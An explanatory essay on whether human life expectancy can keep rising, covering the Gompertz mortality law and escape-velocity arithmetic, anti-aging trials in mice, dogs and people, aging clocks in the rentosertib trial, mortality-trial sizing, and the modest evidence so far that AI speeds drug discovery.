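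But the group of leading regions changed over time. The western part of inner London rose from 132nd place to first for men between 2005 and 2019, and some of that rise may reflect healthier, wealthier people moving in. When Bonnet and colleagues followed the regions that led in the 1990s, they found that gains there had slowed. Their comparison makes an imminent ceiling on life expectancy less likely, but it does not show that the average European can gain years as fast as the leaders have.

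Bonnet and colleagues recall that in the 1960s many people thought progress was over because doctors had nearly eliminated the big infectious diseases. The cardiovascular revolution then brought further gains, and better treatment of cancer and dementia might do the same. In Salon's *Age limit* (2024), the demographer Shripad Tuljapurkar says that people now die of different things than they did 30 or 40 years ago. In South Korea, the lifetime chance of dying of Alzheimer's disease rose from 0.7% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2025. An optimist sees the disease as a new target for medicine. Olshansky compares the situation to a game of Whac-a-Mole in which more moles come up, and faster, the longer people live.

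### The Gompertz law

The Whac-a-Mole comparison has a mathematical form. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that the risk of death grows by a roughly constant percentage with each year of adult life. If μ(x) is the *mortality hazard* at age x, meaning the chance of dying within a year at that age, then

μ(x) = a·exp(bx)

where a sets the overall level of risk and b sets how steeply it rises with age. (Strictly, the hazard is a rate at each instant, but for all but the very old the two are nearly equal.) In modern populations b is about 0.09, so the hazard rises about 9% per year of age and doubles roughly every eight years (ln 2 / 0.09 = 7.7). An 80-year-old is about 37 times as likely to die within the year as a 40-year-old. The law is a good approximation from early adulthood to about 90. It fails for children, and the data are thin for the very old.

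If medicine halved the risk of death at every age, a 70-year-old woman would have the risk that a 62.3-year-old woman has now, because the risk doubles every 7.7 years. The same holds at every other adult age, so the survival curve would move 7.7 years to the right. This would add only seven or eight years to life expectancy at birth, and people who are already old would gain less. On this model, a 70-year-old who had 16 years left would have about 21.7.

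Curing a single disease would have even less effect. South Korea's statistical office estimates that eliminating cancer would raise life expectancy by 3.3 years, down from 4.5 years in its 2005 estimate (김, 2026, *기대수명 84.0년 '역대 최고'…남녀 격차 5.6년 '역대 최소'*). Eliminating heart disease would add 1.1 years. Cancer accounts for 19.4% of deaths over a Korean lifetime, and by the Gompertz formula, cutting the risk of death by 19.4% at every adult age would add about 2.4 years. The office's estimate for cancer is higher because cancer kills many people relatively young.

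The formula also helps explain why life expectancy can rise in a straight line. Each halving of mortality adds the same 7.7 years, so if death rates fall by a constant percentage every year, life expectancy grows by a constant number of years. Death rates have fallen exponentially, just as the time horizon has grown exponentially, but an exponential fall in death rates produces a linear rise in life expectancy.

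### The condition for escape velocity

To include medical progress, let the hazard at every age fall at a steady rate r. In year t, a person of age x then faces the hazard

μ(x, t) = a·exp(bx − rt)

Now follow one person who is x₀ years old in year 0. After t years this person is x₀ + t years old, and the hazard has become

a·exp(b(x₀ + t) − rt) = a·exp(bx₀)·exp((b − r)t)

Aging raises a person's risk of death at rate b, while medical progress lowers it at rate r. If r is less than b, the risk still rises, but more slowly than it would from aging alone. If r equals b, the risk stays constant, and if r is greater than b, it falls.

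Remaining life expectancy also stops shrinking when r = b. The exponent bx − rt equals b(x − (r/b)t), so progress moves the survival curve to the right by r/b years every calendar year. Escape velocity requires a shift of one year per calendar year, so r must equal b.

Some rates and their consequences, with b at 0.09:

| Yearly fall in mortality at each age (r) | Shift in survival per calendar year | Time for a person's own risk to double |
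|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.7 years |
| 0.7% | 0.08 years | 8.4 years |
| 1.5% | 0.17 years | 9.2 years |
| 3% | 0.33 years | 11.6 years |
| 6% | 0.67 years | 23 years |
| 9% | 1 year | never |

A realistic r, the yearly rate at which mortality falls, is about 1.5% for old people in rich countries. Bonnet and colleagues found that the probability of dying between 75 and 84 fell by 1.4% a year for men and 1.6% for women from 1992 to 2019. At that pace, survival shifts to later ages by about two months (0.17 years) per calendar year, and the pace would have to rise about sixfold to reach escape velocity. This estimate is rough because the chance of dying over a whole decade of life falls a little more slowly than the yearly hazard does. Correcting for this brings the required increase closer to fivefold. For women aged 55 to 74 in the 2010s, the yearly fall was only 0.7%, which would have to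 rise about thirteenfold. The fastest decline Bonnet and colleagues report for any age group in any decade was 2.4% a year, among men aged 35 to 54.

The condition is close to de Grey's figure of about 10% a year, which is a demanding rate. After 30 years at 9% a year, death rates at every adult age would have fallen by 93%, and a 90-year-old would have the risk that a 60-year-old has today.

People at escape velocity would still die. Under the Gompertz model, a 70-year-old woman with a life expectancy of 16 more years has about a 1.9% chance of dying this year. If her annual risk stayed at that level, she would live another 51 years on average, and half of the women in her position would die within 36 years. Her period life expectancy would remain 16 years throughout, because its calculation excludes future declines in death rates.

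### What past death rates cannot show

These series show the pace of progress under past medicine, which came mostly from better hygiene, vaccines, safer childbirth and treatments for individual diseases. Anyone who expects more of the same can reasonably forecast gains of one to three months a year. The series can't show the effect of a new kind of treatment, such as the drugs against aging itself that researchers are now testing.

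The Gompertz formula shows why such a treatment could break the trend. Past progress has mainly lowered the level of risk, a, and left the slope, b, nearly unchanged. James Vaupel and others proposed that the slope is close to fixed within a species. *Biodemography of Aging, Celebrating James W. Vaupel, PhD* (Christensen, 2023) describes comparisons of several primate populations that support this view. On this view, life expectancy can keep improving, but we probably can't slow the rate of aging. If it also holds for future treatments, every gain has to come from lowering the level of risk, and the sixfold gap remains.

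For a 50-year-old woman with a remaining life expectancy of 32 years, halving the risk of death at every later age would add about seven years. Halving the slope from age 50 onward, so that her risk doubled every 15 years instead of every 7.5, would add about 19. It would also halve the pace of further progress she would need to reach escape velocity, from 9% to 4.5% a year. Nobody has shown that any treatment can halve the slope in humans.

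Researchers also dispute whether human lifespan has a fixed biological limit. In 2016 the geneticist Jan Vijg and colleagues argued that the maximum age at death had levelled off at around 115. *Arguing Against the Appearance of a Limit to Human Life Span* (Fight Aging!, 2017) describes a 2017 reply that examined the longest-lived people in the United States, Britain, France and Japan for each year since 1968 and found no evidence of a limit. Vijg maintains that nobody has found a flaw in the 2016 data. So few people reach such ages that a handful of deaths can change the apparent trend.

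The Gompertz law suggests that extreme ages would be very rare with or without a fixed limit to lifespan, so whether such a limit exists matters less than it seems to. By age 110 the chance of dying within a year is around one half, and even if it rose no further, only about one in 1,000 people who reached 110 would reach 120. Andrade and colleagues say that the slowdown they forecast is not evidence for or against a fixed limit. Olshansky argues for a biologically based limit to life expectancy, but calls it "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and thinks that treatments for aging could break through it. Much of his disagreement with the optimists is therefore about how much medicine can raise life expectancy without such treatments.

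Death rates would also be slow to change after a success. If a drug worked only in people who began taking it at 50, it would not affect mortality at 80 for the first 30 years.

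## Trials of treatments against aging

The surest way to test whether a drug slows aging is to give it to half of a large group, give the other half a placebo, and wait until most of the group has died. Researchers have done this with dozens of drugs in mice and have begun to do it in dogs. In people, they have so far measured things that change sooner, such as lean mass or blood proteins, and nobody yet knows how well these changes predict a longer life.

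### Lifespan in mice

The most reliable mouse results come from the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging supports. Many other studies used a single inbred strain or control mice that died young, as *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* points out, and other groups have repeated few of these studies. If the control mice are sickly, a drug that only treats their illness appears to slow aging. The program therefore uses genetically varied mice of both sexes and runs each study at three sites, with enough animals for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan even if one site produces no data. It also publishes its negative results.

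The program's best-known success is rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients to suppress the immune system. Rapamycin inhibits mTOR, a protein that regulates cell growth. In 2009 the program reported that the drug extended the lives of mice that started taking it at 20 months, roughly equivalent to age 60 in people. A later study tripled the dose, and median lifespan rose by 23% in males and 26% in females, according to *Rapamycin-mediated lifespan increase in mice is dose and sex dependent*. At least twelve other groups have tested its effect on mouse lifespan, and the review *Bench to bedside* calls it the most reproducible compound of its kind.

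*Rapamycin‐mediated mouse lifespan extension* provides fairly good evidence that rapamycin slows several kinds of decline in mice, rather than extending life only by preventing one common cause of death, such as tumors. Treated mice, killed for examination at 22 months, had less damage in the heart, liver and tendons, and a drug that only prevented tumors would be unlikely to protect tendons.

Two other findings are less encouraging. Rapamycin combined with the diabetes drug metformin extended median lifespan by up to 26% in females and 23% in males, which was not significantly better than the same dose of rapamycin alone in earlier experiments. De Grey's route to longevity escape velocity needs the benefits of successive treatments to add up, and here they apparently didn't. Some drugs also work in only one sex. In *Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone* (2025),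 the three compounds lengthened the lives of male mice but not females. Since a drug's effect can differ even between the sexes of one species, an effect seen in mice can easily be absent in humans.

There's no good reason to expect a 25% gain in mice to carry over to humans, for whom it would add 20 years to a life of 80. Laboratory mice die largely of cancer, and they live in clean cages where a weakened immune system does them little harm. Humans live about 30 times as long as mice, so our bodies may already have some of the protection that rapamycin gives a mouse.

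### Dogs

Dogs are a useful intermediate step because they share our homes, suffer many of our diseases of old age, and have lifespans short enough for a lifespan trial to finish within a few years. The Dog Aging Project, a group of American universities, is running TRIAD, a placebo-controlled trial of rapamycin. It plans to enroll 580 large dogs aged seven or older, treat them for a year, and follow them for two more, with lifespan as the main outcome.

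The company Loyal has gone further with regulators. Its daily pill for older dogs, LOY-002, is in a placebo-controlled trial of about 1,300 animals. In February 2025 the FDA's veterinary center accepted that the drug had a "reasonable expectation of effectiveness" for extending the lives of older dogs. This is one requirement for conditional approval, which lets a company sell an animal drug for up to five years while it collects the remaining evidence. Loyal still had to satisfy the agency about safety and manufacturing. The decision meant that the FDA was willing to treat a longer life as a legitimate purpose for a dog drug, not that LOY-002 had been shown to lengthen life.

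### Rapamycin and metformin in people

The largest placebo-controlled trials of rapamycin in healthy people are still small. In PEARL, 114 people aged 50 to 85 took a placebo, 5 mg of rapamycin or 10 mg of rapamycin once a week for 48 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and *Influence of rapamycin on safety and healthspan metrics after one year* reports similar rates of adverse events in all groups, except that people taking the drug had more stomach and bowel symptoms. *Which Approach to Choose to Counteract Musculoskeletal Aging?* reports that the 10 mg dose increased lean mass and reduced reported pain, at least in women, and that people on 5 mg reported better general health and emotional well-being. It adds that neither dose significantly changed bone density or the fat around the organs.

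These results are hard to interpret. When researchers test many outcomes in a few dozen people per group, some will probably improve by chance, and it's odd that the two doses improved different things. PEARL is reasonable evidence that healthy people can tolerate a low weekly dose for a year, but it was far too small and short to test for an effect on lifespan. Other trials have found that everolimus, a close relative of rapamycin, improved some aspects of immune function in healthy older people after 6 to 16 weeks.

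The best-known plan for a larger trial is TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin). It would give metformin or a placebo to about 3,000 people without diabetes, aged 65 to 79, and follow them for around six years. Its main outcome would be the time until a person dies or first has a heart attack, stroke, heart failure, cancer or dementia. A drug against aging should delay most of these.

TAME's organizers first discussed the plan with the FDA in 2015, and ten years later they still lacked the money to run it in full. Metformin is a cheap generic drug, so no company would earn much if the trial succeeded. The scientific case for metformin has also weakened. The Interventions Testing Program found that metformin alone did not significantly extend lifespan in mice. British records had suggested that people with diabetes who took metformin outlived people without diabetes, but a later Danish study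 did not find this advantage. TAME's design would still be valuable because it could be reused to test a better drug.

Smaller trials test whether treatments affect the biology thought to underlie aging. *REPROGRAM* plans to give 60 people aged 70 or over metformin, fisetin or spermidine for three weeks, then count the senescent cells in samples of their fat. Senescent cells are damaged cells that have stopped dividing and can inflame surrounding tissue. A drop in their number would show that a drug reaches its target in older people, but researchers would still need to test whether the drop improves health.

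### Partial reprogramming

Partial reprogramming aims to reverse an aging process, whereas most drugs in these trials aim to slow one. Chemical marks on and around a cell's DNA affect which genes are active, and these marks change with age. In 2006 the biologist Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes can return an adult cell to a state much like that of an embryonic stem cell. A cell that reverts fully is no longer specialized and can form a tumor. Partial reprogramming exposes cells to the genes' effects more briefly or weakly, in the hope that a nerve cell, for example, will regain younger marks and remain a nerve cell.

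ER-100 is the first treatment of this kind in a clinical trial, according to *Optic Neuropathies and ER-100* by its developer, the Boston company Life Biosciences. It uses a harmless virus to carry three of Yamanaka's four genes into the eye, leaving out one that is linked to cancer. The genes are active only while the patient takes an antibiotic, so doctors can switch them off. The trial includes people with glaucoma or with NAION, a sudden loss of blood supply to the optic nerve.

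Fortune (2026) reported in January that the FDA had cleared the trial of ER-100. In April, an ophthalmologist in Glendale, California, injected the treatment into the left eye of a man in his early 70s with advanced glaucoma, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). In July, The Ophthalmologist's *ER-100 Enters Optic Neuropathy Trial* (2026) carried the company's announcement of its first patient. University of Georgia's *Longevity Startup Doses First Human in Bid to Reverse Age-Related Sight Loss* says that the trial is to treat around 18 adults over about a year and that the treatment restored vision in monkeys. The trial is meant to test safety and tolerability, with up to five years of follow-up, according to Veeva's trial listing.

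The eye is a sensible place to start because it is small, doctors can examine it directly, and a virus injected there mostly stays there. For the same reasons, the trial can show little about aging in the rest of the body. If patients see better, that will be strong evidence that partial reprogramming can repair one type of human cell. Treating other organs would then require delivering the genes safely to the liver, the heart and the brain, where a single tumor could cancel the benefit.

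### Aging clocks and rentosertib

Because lifespan trials take so long, many researchers hope to use an aging clock as a *surrogate endpoint*, a quick measurement that replaces a slow outcome such as death. Xiao, Lau and colleagues (2026) describe protein-based clocks in *Proteomic aging clocks in epidemiological studies*. Researchers measure thousands of proteins in the blood of many people, then train a model to use those measurements to predict each person's age or risk of death. If a 67-year-old man's blood proteins resemble those of a typical 64-year-old, the model gives him a biological age of 64.

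The most prominent test of such clocks in a drug trial so far involves rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine designed with AI. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. The trial, which mainly aimed to check safety, compared three dosing schedules with a placebo in 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites over 12 weeks. Patients taking 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 ml of lung capacity, while the placebo group lost 20.3 ml, according to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*.

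The aging study, published in *Nature Biotechnology* in September 2026, is a second analysis of the same trial. It covers 42 of the patients, about 11 per group, who gave blood at the start and after two, four and twelve weeks. The researchers measured 2,841 proteins and ran the results through six aging clocks built by different teams. All six gave lower ages for patients on the drug, while the placebo group changed little. *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows* (Öz, 2026) reports that by week four, the estimates from clocks trained to predict calendar age had fallen by 2.71 to 3.46 years.

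Öz attributes those figures to the group taking 60 mg once a day, but The Next Web attributes them to the group taking 30 mg twice a day. Insilico publicized rounder and larger numbers, a fall of roughly three years on average and up to six on one measure (Vincent (2026), in *Insilico’s co-CEO hopes ‘we might have a chance to stop biological aging’*). The researchers did not choose one figure as the overall effect.

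The journal published *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial* (Zhavoronkov, 2026) with the referees' reports and the replies to them, which show how the claims changed. Six clocks, three dosing schedules and three later blood samples gave 54 comparisons, of which 21 were statistically significant. A referee pointed out that the clocks share many proteins, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. In response, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the patients' labels at random and counted the significant comparisons. The average was 0.15 per shuffle, so chance alone is a poor explanation for 21.

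The cause of the shift is unclear. Pulmonary fibrosis inflames the body and changes many of the proteins that clocks use to estimate age, so a drug that treated only the lungs would probably make the blood look younger. The researchers replied that patients whose lungs improved most weren't consistently the ones whose clock readings fell most. But lung capacity is only one measure of the disease, and a patient's inflammation could ease without any change in it. The researchers also found a large overlap between the proteins that rentosertib altered and the proteins in the clocks. They removed this analysis after a referee objected that it was circular, since clocks consist of proteins that change with age and poor health.

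The 60 mg group had the best lung results, but taking 30 mg twice a day produced the most consistent fall in clock readings, with nine significant comparisons against seven. If the drug acts on aging separately from the lungs, perhaps a steadier level in the blood matters more for aging. With about 11 people per group, the difference between the groups could as easily be noise.

The shift was also largest at week four and had partly faded on many clocks by week twelve. If rentosertib slowed aging, one would expect the difference from placebo to keep growing. Zhavoronkov's team found that only 5% to 9% of the changes in individual proteins had disappeared by week twelve, which suggests that the drug was still working and that the clocks may handle short-term changes badly. Before treatment, the clocks' typical errors in these patients ranged from 5.4 to 16.2 years. Constant errors cancel out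 when researchers compare a patient's readings over time, but errors this large show that the clocks were used in conditions far from those they were built for.

The study included only patients who completed the trial, which left out seven who had stopped because of liver toxicity. In the published version, Insilico's researchers toned down their claims about aging and presented the work as a "blueprint" for adding clocks to disease trials. One referee accepted the paper, remarking that they had answered the concerns "mainly by backtracking on their claims." In a New York Times story republished as The Star's *Early data indicates an AI-generated drug could slow ageing* (2026), Vadim Gladyshev, who helped build one of the clocks, called it the first study to show very clearly that predicted biological age can be lowered, but acknowledged that it was far from conclusive. Both comments seem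 right, because the study is good evidence that the drug changes what the clocks measure but weak evidence that it changes aging.

JST's *Four-month oral administration of PAI-1 inhibitor* (2026) reports that relatively healthy older people who took a drug called TM5614 for four months had biological ages two to three years lower on average. Lung disease can't explain that result, but treating it as evidence of longer life still assumes that people with a lower biological age live longer.

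### Why a lower reading may not mean a longer life

Clocks predict illness and death to some extent. *Associations of proteomic age clocks with lifestyle risk factors* found that, in two European populations, people with older clock readings had higher rates of heart disease, dementia and death. Adding the clocks to existing predictors of death improved prediction slightly but significantly.

A measure that predicts mortality well can still be a bad surrogate, because a treatment can change the measure without reducing the risk of death. A model that estimates age from photographs would predict mortality quite well, since people who look old usually are, but dyeing a man's hair would lower his estimated age without extending his life. Pfizer developed torcetrapib to raise HDL cholesterol because people with high HDL have fewer heart attacks. The drug raised HDL by about 70%, but in 2006 the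 company stopped a trial of 15,000 patients because more people were dying on the drug than without it.

Fight Aging!'s *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data* notes that any given aging clock may overestimate or underestimate a treatment's effect, and that nobody can tell in advance which. To validate a clock, researchers would need several treatments that lower its readings and lengthen lives, with larger reductions corresponding to longer lives. At least for the first few drugs, showing this would require the slow trials that clocks are supposed to replace.

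### How long a mortality trial takes

Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's founder, told The Wall Street Journal that proving an anti-aging effect would take about a decade. A rough calculation shows why.

Suppose rentosertib's clock results are literally true, and a drug gives 70-year-olds the death rate of people three years younger. With the Gompertz slope of 0.09, this multiplies their risk of death by exp(−0.09 × 3), or 0.76. If 2% of untreated people die each year, about 1.5% of treated people do. In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, the expected number of deaths after a year would be 20 without the drug and 15 with it. Two groups with identical risks would differ by at least five deaths nearly half the time, so this difference would not show that the drug reduces mortality.

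What matters is the number of deaths, and a standard formula gives the total needed in two equal groups:

D = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

HR is the ratio of the two death rates, here 0.76. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Since ln HR is −0.27, the trial needs about 431 deaths. Over five years, 9.6% of untreated and 7.4% of treated participants would die, or 8.5% on average, so the trial needs about 5,100 participants to reach 431 deaths.

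The same calculation for other benefits and lengths of follow-up:

| Treated people have the death rate of people younger by | Deaths needed | Participants if followed 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3,876 | 69,000 | 42,000 | 22,000 |
| 3 years | 431 | 8,300 | 5,100 | 2,600 |
| 7.7 years (risk halved) | 66 | 1,500 | 910 | 470 |

To detect a benefit a third as large, a trial must record nine times as many deaths. A trial could therefore quickly show that a drug with a very large effect works, but a first drug is more likely to have a modest effect, and few organizations could pay for a trial large enough to detect it.

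The table uses a constant death rate of 2%, but the rate would rise as participants aged. Allowing for that reduces the 5,100 to a little over 4,000. Other factors raise the number, since volunteers tend to be healthier than average and some stop taking the drug. If a quarter of the treated group stopped at the start, the trial would need about 820 deaths instead of 431.

The calculation also assumes that participants get the full benefit on the first day. A drug that slowed aging by 30% would give a participant an advantage of less than four months after one year and 18 months after five. The average advantage over a five-year trial would be only about nine months, so the trial would need even more people than the number in the first row of the table. Mouse trials avoid this problem because nearly all the mice die within about three years, so observing 431 deaths takes little more than 431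 mice.

If recruiting takes two years, follow-up five, and the final analysis one, the trial lasts eight years. It can start only after smaller trials have settled the dose and checked safety. Zhavoronkov's estimate of a decade is therefore plausible for a drug with a large effect but optimistic for one with a small effect. More participants can shorten the follow-up, but the table shows how expensive that is.

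TAME's combined outcome partly solves this problem. If 6% of untreated people had one of its events each year, and the drug reduced that rate by the same 24%, a five-year trial would need about 1,800 people instead of 5,100. But a drug could succeed by delaying heart attacks and strokes without affecting aging more broadly, so researchers would have to check that it delayed several of the diseases.

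### What regulators accept

Regulators approve a drug when it helps patients live longer, feel better or function better, or when it improves a surrogate measure that earlier trials have tied to those outcomes. Blood pressure and LDL cholesterol qualify as surrogates because many drugs that lowered them also prevented heart attacks or strokes. For serious diseases, the FDA can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit, usually on condition that the company confirms the benefit later.

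Aging clocks don't qualify under either route today. The Next Web notes that no regulator licenses a drug on the basis that it lowers proteomic age. TAME's combined outcome is the closest to an acceptable endpoint for aging in people, because every event in it is already accepted as an outcome in trials of individual diseases.

Rentosertib is following the ordinary route to approval, as a treatment for a disease. In July 2026 it entered phase 3, the large trials that usually precede approval, for pulmonary fibrosis. Regulators already accept lung capacity as a measure of a treatment's effect on that disease.

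Governments are funding some of the missing work. The US health research agency ARPA-H committed $144 million in March 2026 to developing biomarkers of aging and testing drugs to slow it, according to Bozrova (2026), in *From snake oil to biohacking*. Finished trials could also provide some evidence. If a trial recorded deaths and stored its participants' blood, researchers can run the samples through today's aging clocks and check whether a fall in the readings accompanied longer survival, without waiting for new participants to grow old.

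## What AI has done so far for biomedical research

AI could speed up progress on aging by supplying better drugs or by getting drugs through trials sooner. Rentosertib, the lung drug that lowered patients' aging-clock readings, is the best-documented attempt so far. Insilico Medicine's software identified its target protein at the end of 2019, and the company hopes for approval in September 2030. AI probably saved between one and three and a half years at the start, but the nine years after that look much like those of any other drug.

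### The usual path to approval

A drug usually starts from a *target*, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) whose activity seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a compound that changes this activity without doing much harm. The best one becomes the *preclinical candidate*, which the company tests in animals before giving it to people. Human trials then come in three phases, for which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the FDA's figures:

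| Phase | Question | People | Usual length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

At these rates, about six of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) reports that 7.9% reach approval and that the whole path from research to approval takes 12 to 15 years. FDA review takes only about ten months of that time, down from almost 27 months in 1992.

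Clinical development has recently slowed. The median time in clinical development was ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that collects data on the drug industry. Yet the phases in the table add up to less than seven years even at their longest. Part of the difference is the wait between trials, which grew by three months in 2025. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* lists this longer wait among the reasons that productivity gains did not last.

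### Finding targets and designing molecules

Insilico's software looked for a new drug target for pulmonary fibrosis by ranking proteins using data from scarred tissue, networks of biological interactions, published papers and patents, and a score for each protein's relevance to aging. TNIK, a little-explored protein, ranked highest in the class the software was searching. A second program generated molecules to block TNIK, and chemists made and tested them.

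*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from target to preclinical candidate took about 18 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) says this step now takes 12 to 18 months on average, compared with a usual two and a half to four years. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives the usual time as three to five years. The speed-up is therefore between 1.7-fold (18 months instead of 30) and fivefold (12 months instead of 60), depending mostly on which usual time is used for comparison.

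Insilico supplied the figures for its own speed, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* urges caution about both the 18 months and the reported cost of about $150,000. No second team was timed working on the same disease without AI. An average over candidates also leaves out any projects that never produced one. Still, Insilico has nominated 31 candidates, and regulators have cleared 13 of them for human trials. Some gain in speed seems likely, though a company with enough chemists could also reach these numbers by running more projects at once.

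The time saved is modest relative to the whole path from target to approval. If Insilico keeps to its schedule, rentosertib will take about ten years and nine months. The early stage would have taken one to three and a half years longer at the usual pace, so AI will have cut the total by between 9% and 25%. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the early stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). The drug candidate was ready around the middle of 2021, more than five years before the first patient entered phase 3.

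Evidence with a comparison group is rare in this field, but some exists for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A drug team that needed a protein's structure could once wait months for specialists to work it out, and can now get a prediction in minutes. Although that task became thousands of times faster, a 2025 study cited in OpenAI's paper found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted only 45% to 49% more experimental protein structures than comparable peers. The true effect could be smaller, because the most productive laboratories may also have been the first to adopt AlphaFold.

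### Work in the laboratory

Most use of AI in biology is more ordinary. According to OpenAI, about 200,000 people a week use ChatGPT for graduate-level or professional work in the life sciences, and about three quarters of them use it to find and compare papers. This presumably saves them a lot of time, but they still have to run experiments.

In a self-driving laboratory, an AI system proposes experiments, robots carry them out, and the system uses the results to plan the next round. OpenAI says that such laboratories shorten this cycle from months to days. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to choose conditions for making proteins outside living cells. Over six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 conditions and cut the cost of production by 40%. The problem suited the method well because there were no animals or patients to wait for and a machine could measure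 every result.

OpenAI used a similar loop with Retro Biosciences, a company that works on cellular reprogramming. Four proteins, made by the Yamanaka genes, reset a cell's identity, and ER-100 uses three of those genes. OpenAI generated variants of the proteins, and Retro tested them in the laboratory. Better reprogramming factors would be useful for treating aging, and AI is good at searching through thousands of protein variants. But even if the proteins were designed quickly, doctors would still have to follow treated patients for years to rule out tumors.

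Anthropic's discovery of a new enzyme system in September 2026 shows the same imbalance in a more extreme form. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reports that about 950 agents running the company's Claude model searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, equal to ten working years for one person. The system's function was still unknown in early October. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. But Anthropic had said, according to The New York Times, that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them.

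Even if the new system turns out to be as useful as CRISPR, a therapy based on it could still take years to develop. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier demonstrated CRISPR gene editing in 2012, and the FDA approved the first therapy based on it in late 2023. A search that took 21 hours instead of ten years would be a great help, but it would not shorten the 11 years between discovery and approval.

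### Success and failure in trials

AI could also help by designing drugs that fail less often. The most cited figures come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs in that analysis succeeded in phase 1, or about 87%, and four of ten succeeded in phase 2. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts historical success rates at 40% to 65% in phase 1 and about 40% in phase 2.

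These samples are so small that the 95% intervals for the success rates run from 68% to 97% in phase 1 and from 12% to 74% in phase 2. The first barely includes the FDA's figure of 70% for drugs in general, and under the second, AI could have nearly doubled phase 2 success or cut it by two thirds. Companies also disagree about what counts as AI-discovered, and much of the data comes from their own announcements, as *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out.

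The IQVIA Institute has since made a better comparison. It checked that each program really used AI, and compared AI programs at small companies with programs at similar companies that didn't use it. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 75% of the AI programs succeeded in phase 1 over the latest three years, well above the rate for the comparison group. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2. Too few AI drugs have finished phase 3 for a meaningful comparison, and the sample is still small overall.

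*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible reason why AI would help in phase 1 and not in phase 2. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, including whether people tolerate it and how their bodies absorb and remove it. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. If this explanation is right, AI has become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates and processes well, but is no better than human researchers at identifying which targets matter.

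*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programs work on well-established biology and chemistry, where unexpected safety problems are rarer. If so, the same companies might have done nearly as well in phase 1 without AI. IQVIA's comparison doesn't settle this, because it matched companies by type and size, and companies that use AI may still choose safer projects. Roland notes that most of the AI programs designed molecules for known targets.

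Either way, better molecule design helps aging research less than better knowledge of targets would. Researchers already have molecules, such as rapamycin, that people seem to tolerate, but they don't know which targets a drug should act on to slow aging in humans. They can't find out whether a target is the right one just by designing a better molecule for it.

Higher phase 1 success also does little to increase the number of approved drugs. If AI raised phase 1 success from 70% to 87% and changed nothing else, about eight of every 100 drugs entering trials would get through phase 3, up from six. Even a 100% success rate in phase 1 would raise the number only to nine. Doubling phase 2 success to 66% instead would raise it to almost 13. According to ProMarket, Boston Consulting Group also concluded that the reported rates would have a positive but modest net effect, and it had to assume that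 AI drugs would do as well as others in phase 3.

Several early AI drugs failed. OpenAI credits the British company Exscientia with producing the first AI-designed molecule to enter human trials in under 12 months. Its developers dropped that molecule, DSP-1181, after phase 1, although it appeared safe (discussed in *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*). *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy and that BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial. Most drugs fail, so a handful of failures doesn't count heavily against AI, but they do show that a fast start doesn't prevent later failure.

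The successes are also tentative. Rentosertib's lung results come from a small trial, and AJMC gives a 95% interval for the placebo group's average change in lung capacity that runs from a loss of 116 ml to a gain of 76 ml. The phase 3 trial, with 320 patients treated for a year, should give a much clearer answer.

### Approvals

As of November 18, 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered or AI-designed drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* lists 46 new drugs approved by October 9.

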